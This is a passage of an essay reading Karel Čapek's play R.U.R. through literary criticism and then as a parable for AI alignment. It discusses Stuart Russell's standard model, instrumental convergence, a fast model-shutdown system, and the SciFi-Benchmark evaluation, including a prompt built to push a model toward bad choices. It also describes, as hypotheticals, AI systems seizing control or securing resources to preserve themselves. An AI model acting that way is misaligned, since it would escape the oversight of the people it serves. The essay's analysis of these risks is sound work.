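Kinyon reads Damon through Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, and should do so from duty rather than for gain. Damon demands living bodies as if he were the law itself. When Alquist picks him for dissection, Damon asks why it has to be him, asking for an exception to his own rule. He later staggers back in from the dissecting room and stammers "I live", which Kinyon reads as the moment he becomes an individual. Čapek distrusted this idea of duty. In a book on the misuse of words, also from 1920, he wrote that an executioner has a clear conscience because he is only doing his duty.

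Kant's ideas fit Damon less well than Hegel's fit Radius. Damon has the practical aim of stopping the robots from dying out, and Kant would have condemned treating a thinking being as laboratory material. Kinyon also refers to Damon's death, though he leaves the stage alive. But she doesn't need Kant for her main observation, which is that Damon gives an order on behalf of all robots and discovers what it means only when it applies to him.

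She then traces the word *pán* ("sir", "master" or "lord") through the Czech text. Radius wants to be *pán* of people, Primus calls Alquist *pane* when he pleads for Helena, and Alquist prays to God with the same word. In the Genesis passage, God tells the first couple to rule over every living thing, and the Czech verb, *panujte*, also comes from *pán*. Primus and Helena therefore receive the same kind of authority that people once gave themselves over the robots.

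The echo is real, and an earlier exchange strengthens it. When Damon says that robots had to kill and dominate in order to be like people, Alquist answers that nothing is less like mankind than its own image. An hour later he reads aloud that God made man in his image. But Kinyon goes too far when she says that Alquist proclaims man's return as lord of the universe. The command to rule comes from the passage he reads. When he speaks for himself, he calls himself God's most worthless servant and talks of love, tears and ruins.

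### What Čapek thought of it

Čapek was less satisfied with *R.U.R.* than with any of his other plays. According to Fox, he considered it a failure because critics nearly always took it for an updated *Frankenstein*, a satire on capitalism or an attack on some current ideology. The Nevada paper had called it "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". He had meant it partly as a comedy and partly as a statement of faith in human survival, but it had given him a reputation as a pessimist. But in 1935 he himself compared it to an older story, calling it a modern version of the legend of the golem, the clay servant that a Prague rabbi supposedly brought to life.

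Čapek gave his fullest explanation of the play in *The Saturday Review* in 1923, after Shaw, Chesterton and others had debated it in London. He described it as half a comedy of science, in which "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands," as Jordan quotes him, and half a comedy of truth, in which the characters oppose one another and all of them are right. Domin is right that technology frees people from hard labour, and Alquist is right that it demoralises them. Busman is right that only industry can meet modern needs, Helena is right to fear the machinery, and even the robots are right to revolt. Čapek thought that real social conflicts were also between decent ideals.

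This is a good reason not to treat Alquist's last speech as Čapek's verdict on the other characters. Alquist's view is one of several that the play treats as true, and he is the only human left alive to speak.

Čapek also had doubts about the scene. In a letter to his future wife, the actress Olga Scheinpflugová, he wrote that he had been unwell and had searched almost convulsively for some resolution "in agreement and love". Kinyon, who quotes the letter, points out that his adverb, *křečovitě*, comes from *křeč*, the word for the cramp that seizes the robots. So he intended the ending to be hopeful but was no more certain than Corbin that it was convincing.

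## Is the play a good parable for the AI alignment problem?

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In *R.U.R.*, the managers' behavior fits this problem fairly well, but the robots' behavior fits it much less well.

In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces the alignment problem to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Outside the laboratory, people can almost never state everything they care about, so a capable machine may achieve exactly what they asked for at the expense of whatever they left out. Russell compares this to the stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two.

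A related idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals call for the same means. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell's argument that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation and gains resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips does not hate you, but it can make paperclips out of your atoms.

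### From Asimov to 2026

Isaac Asimov, who wrote many of the best-known robot stories in English, called *R.U.R.* "terribly bad" but "immortal for that one word", "robot" (Simanaitis Says, 2017). He was tired of plots in which robots turn on their makers, and from 1942 the robots in his stories obeyed Three Laws. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

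Čapek's robots begin with little more than Asimov's second law, which requires robots to obey humans. Asimov ranks that law below the first, which forbids harming humans. Under his ordering, the robot soldiers in the Balkans would have had to refuse their human commander, and the massacre would not have happened.

In 2026 several writers treated the play as a prophecy. *It's Nothing New* (Common Dreams, 2026), whose writer had played Radius in a college production at 20, said that it had accurately predicted the present crisis. Jeff Peck made the same claim that month in Independent Australia's *Killer robots turn technological utopia into deadly dystopia*. In *More Than a Century Ago, He Saw AI* (2026), Jack Lessenberry remembered the play after hearing that a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI could destroy mankind within ten years. He wrote that the robots "eventually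 develop minds of their own", which leaves out that Gall and Helena deliberately altered the robots' minds.

That July in Oxford, the theatre company Headlong staged *Robota or Prove You're Not*, a new version by Ella Road, who has also written for the television series *Black Mirror*. Road worked from a literal translation by Rajendra Chitnis, who teaches Czech at the University of Oxford. Chitnis writes in the university's *Reimagined Czech classic launches Schwarzman theatre* (2026) that *Robota* "focuses squarely on AI", and especially on the consequences of making it seem human. Road also replaced much of the siege with a love triangle. She kept the apocalyptic ending and added a framing device, which includes a joke that these stories always end that way.

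Čapek's robots show little desire for freedom, although the Schwarzman Centre, where the play ran, wrote in its publicity that the perfect workers "begin to dream of freedom". Radius wants no master, but almost at once he wants to be a master himself, and the robots' manifesto orders everyone back to work.

### Danger without hatred

Many people who work on alignment think that stories of rebellion describe the wrong danger. Russell expects that if machines take control, they will do so while pursuing objectives that people gave them, without needing "some form of emergent consciousness that spontaneously generates its own objectives". *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, an explainer for general readers, describes the worry as being about systems that pursue their goals competently and are indifferent to human welfare, unlike the fictional AI that wakes up and hates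 its creators.

Yudkowsky was harsher in his online book *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), quoted in Charles Rubin's essay for The New Atlantis, where he called the theme of rebellion in early science fiction "outright silly". Human ancestors lived for millions of years in groups where rank decided who got food and mates, so they evolved emotions for detecting exploitation, resenting low status and overthrowing the chief. Yudkowsky thought that an AI, which has no such ancestry, might exterminate humanity but would not make speeches about how humans had become obsolete.

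Radius and the robots who wrote the manifesto do that. However, Yudkowsky was writing about early science fiction in general, and Rubin applied the passage to Čapek. It fits *R.U.R.* less well than a story in which machines become angry without a cause, because Gall made some of the robots more irritable at the request of someone who wanted them to be more like people. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to think that resentment will not appear in a machine by itself, but this does not rule out somebody putting it there. His argument is also weaker for today's language models than for the AI he imagined in 2001. They have no tribal ancestry either, but they learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it by people who resented those with power over them.

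The unaltered robots are closer to what Russell describes. If Stepney is right that they were only following orders, most of the killers in the play felt nothing toward their victims.

Čapek's novel *War with the Newts* (1936) is a better allegory on this point. People use intelligent newts as cheap underwater labour and arm them. As the newts multiply, they need more shallow water, so they begin to destroy the coasts, without any great hatred of the people living there.

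### Seeing people in machines

Another complaint is that uprising stories teach people to see human motives in machines. The World of Weird Things blog post *when machines won't need us anymore* (2025) adds that these stories flatter people by assuming that humans would matter enough to be the obvious enemy of even far superior machines. The post is about robot fiction in general, with examples such as *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*.

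*R.U.R.* is open to the charge. Human actors play the robots, so audiences see human faces and hear human voices from the start. But Čapek also builds the plot around mistakes about robot minds. A writer in J. Weekly notes that Helena sympathises with the robots throughout but still fails to understand them. She gave Radius free use of a library, and she cannot see why a robot that has read about human life would not love humans back.

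Helena has missed what Yudkowsky calls the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever machine is not necessarily kind. The robot Radius, for example, has the biggest brain in the world and understands people well enough to despise them. Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky on this thesis, though he found much of Yudkowsky's wording too full of jargon to judge.

The managers make the opposite mistake. They are so sure that nothing goes on inside a robot that they treat robot cramp as a production fault for more than ten years. A spectator who left the play determined never to see motives in machines would repeat their mistake.

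### Slaves or software

Chitnis thinks Čapek was less interested in technology that imitates people than in the human capacity "to dehumanise other human beings in order to exploit them". He is thinking of workers on the production lines of Ford and Taylor, colonial subjects and slaves. If Chitnis is right, the play is an odd guide to controlling software, because the problem with slavery was the exploitation, not the slaves' goals.

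The play may have more to offer on the moral status of AI systems, meaning whether people could owe them anything for their own sake. The managers' answer in the introductory scene is that the robots want nothing, so nobody can wrong them. Gall then sets out to make them feel pain, to reduce breakages, and nobody in the company asks whether this changes what it owes them. The makers of an artificial mind might likewise decide what it can feel for reasons unrelated to its welfare.

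The comparison between Čapek's robots and AI is harder to make in the scene where Alquist dissects the robot Damon. Damon has a body of living tissue, and he screams when Alquist cuts him. A language model can write about pain because it has learned from what people wrote about it, so its words are much weaker evidence of feeling than Damon's screams.

Seeing the robots as people also changes what counts as a solution. Someone worried about alignment would want the company to test its robots, watch them closely and keep a reliable way of shutting them down. If the robots are people, these measures would keep slaves under control more effectively. Rubin sees the same problem in the idea of a moral machine, which he calls "a safe slave". He adds that owning slaves is bad for the owners' character, and probably worse when the owners depend on the slaves so heavily that they are masters only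 in name.

### Čapek's protest

Čapek objected to the use of his robots in stories about machines. In June 1935 he read that a film shot in Moscow showed mechanical robots, driven by electromagnetic waves, trampling the world. He responded with a column in *Lidové noviny*, refusing "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that "life, love, or rebellion could ever awaken in their cogwheels". He thought the idea either overvalued machinery or insulted life.

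Čapek explained that his own robots came from chemistry. Old Rossum's substance was a material in which life on earth could have developed instead. It would be fully alive only once the robots acquired souls, which he admitted took "considerable inaccuracy and mysticism". He had meant his rebellious robots as a protest against the "mechanical superstition" of the age. Because the public preferred metal robots, he claimed the honour of having been defeated.

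Čapek's view of rebellion is close to that of alignment researchers, who also don't expect machines to become angry. But ruling out anger does not rule out the danger Russell describes, which doesn't depend on it. Čapek was also wrong that machines could not take people's places. Alexander dates the first robot with a real job to 1961, when a one-armed machine called Unimate began pulling hot metal parts from a press at a General Motors plant in New Jersey.

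### What would a good robot be?

Rubin's 2011 essay is the most sustained attempt to use the play to think about machine morality. He criticizes researchers who hoped to build "Friendly AI", including Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI could learn to be friendly by asking its programmers about real and hypothetical decisions, without anyone first writing down a full theory of what is good. Rubin objects that programmers are no better than anyone else at ethics, so the machine would inherit their confusions. If it did become morally wiser than its teachers, they might not be able to tell its help from harm.

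He finds as many as five ideas of a good robot in *R.U.R.* The company promises a robot that obeys people without reward or complaint. Domin wants one that will free mankind from work, while Busman is content with one that sells. Helena wants robots and people to treat each other as equals. At the end, Alquist discovers robots that can love.

Alignment is hard to define because a robot's makers and users may intend different things. The robots who massacred civilians in the Balkans were aligned with the commander who used them, but they did nothing to further Domin's plan for a paradise without labour.

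Rubin's larger complaint is that researchers want to make machines more responsible so that people can be less responsible. Like Jordan, he thinks the people in the play would have died out even if the robots had gone on obeying. Their point is a useful warning about what alignment leaves out, though it depends on the part of the plot that Čapek explains least.

### Where the comparison works and where it fails

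Gall's changes to the robots are the part of the play that best matches the alignment problem. He made them in secret and with good intentions, and he did not find out how the altered robots would behave before the company sold them. Helena hoped that making robots more like people would make them hate people less. She got the more human robots she had asked for, but they hated people more, which is very nearly Russell's story of the genie.

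The company also gave its robots far more ability than most of their jobs required. Rubin wonders what a street sweeper was supposed to do with an astounding intellect and a phenomenal memory. The company sold a universal robot, much as today's AI companies sell general-purpose models, so even robots bought for simple jobs had the extra ability.

The play also shows why people might not stop a technology even when they can. Alexander describes Control Room, OpenAI's system for halting a model, which takes at most 35 seconds to stop it once somebody gives the order. Čapek's managers cannot shut down robots they have already sold. They can halt production, and eventually they do, but for years cheap bread and a full order book give them strong reasons to continue. A fast switch would have helped them only if somebody had been willing to use it while the world still depended on robots.

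The failure of the humans' plan to regain control by withholding Rossum's manuscript is also instructive. Instrumental convergence implies that robots who feared dying out would have a strong reason to seize the manuscript before anyone could withhold it.

A system of the kind that worries Russell would have secured the formula and the scientists first. The robots instead kill Gall, the head of research, and the other managers, and only afterwards discover that they cannot make more robots. This is a terrible blunder even by their own standard, because their manifesto demands that work continue, and work needs workers, who last twenty years at most. That would be true even if most robots did not yet care whether they died out.

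Čapek's robots win because they are strong and numerous and because governments have armed them, not because they outwit anyone. Domin says that a robot never has a new idea. Russell, by contrast, is concerned about machines that are much more capable than the people trying to control them.

The robots' devotion to work offers another comparison with AI alignment, though nobody in the play makes it. Young Rossum designed the robots with whatever a worker needs but left out nearly everything that people work for. With their customers dead, the robots work longer hours and pile up goods that nobody will use, including a billion tons of coal for generations that will never exist. They do this without hatred, and are presumably still pursuing the goal their makers gave them, though it no longer serves a purpose. Čapek was probably mocking the industry of his own day, but this is the closest he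 comes to Russell's machine with a fixed objective.

### Putting the stories to a model

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used *R.U.R.* and other stories to test how AI systems choose in a crisis. The researchers asked a large language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an important decision, which gave them 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books. The model described each decision from memory, turned it into a question and suggested better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. Human volunteers or raters judged a much smaller set, and the researchers kept 264 answers to 51 questions for the evaluation.

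The fictional machines' decisions agreed with the human judgements only 21.2 per cent of the time. A current model agreed 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent when the researchers added a "constitution", a list of rules they had also generated from science fiction.

These scores come from picking answers to described dilemmas, not from observing what a system does when it has a task and the means to carry it out. The low score for fiction is also unsurprising, since stories need something to go wrong. Because the questions come from a model's memory, some get the plot wrong. In the one on *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it sees humans as a threat to itself.

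The researchers cite one rule that the model drew from *R.U.R.*, "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense," as an example of a rule biased towards conflict. It is an especially unfortunate lesson to take from this play, because the killing starts with self-defence, when people arm the robots against the workers who are smashing them.

The model could recall all these plots, so its training data must have included them or accounts of them. It might also have picked up an idea of how an AI is supposed to behave. *SciFi-Benchmark* cannot settle this, because it had no comparison model trained without such stories. Its results do show that a model trained on the stories can still reject most of the choices in them, at least under ordinary conditions. Under a prompt designed to push it towards bad choices, the model without a constitution agreed with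 people only 23.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than the machines in the stories. With a constitution, the figure was 92.3 per cent.
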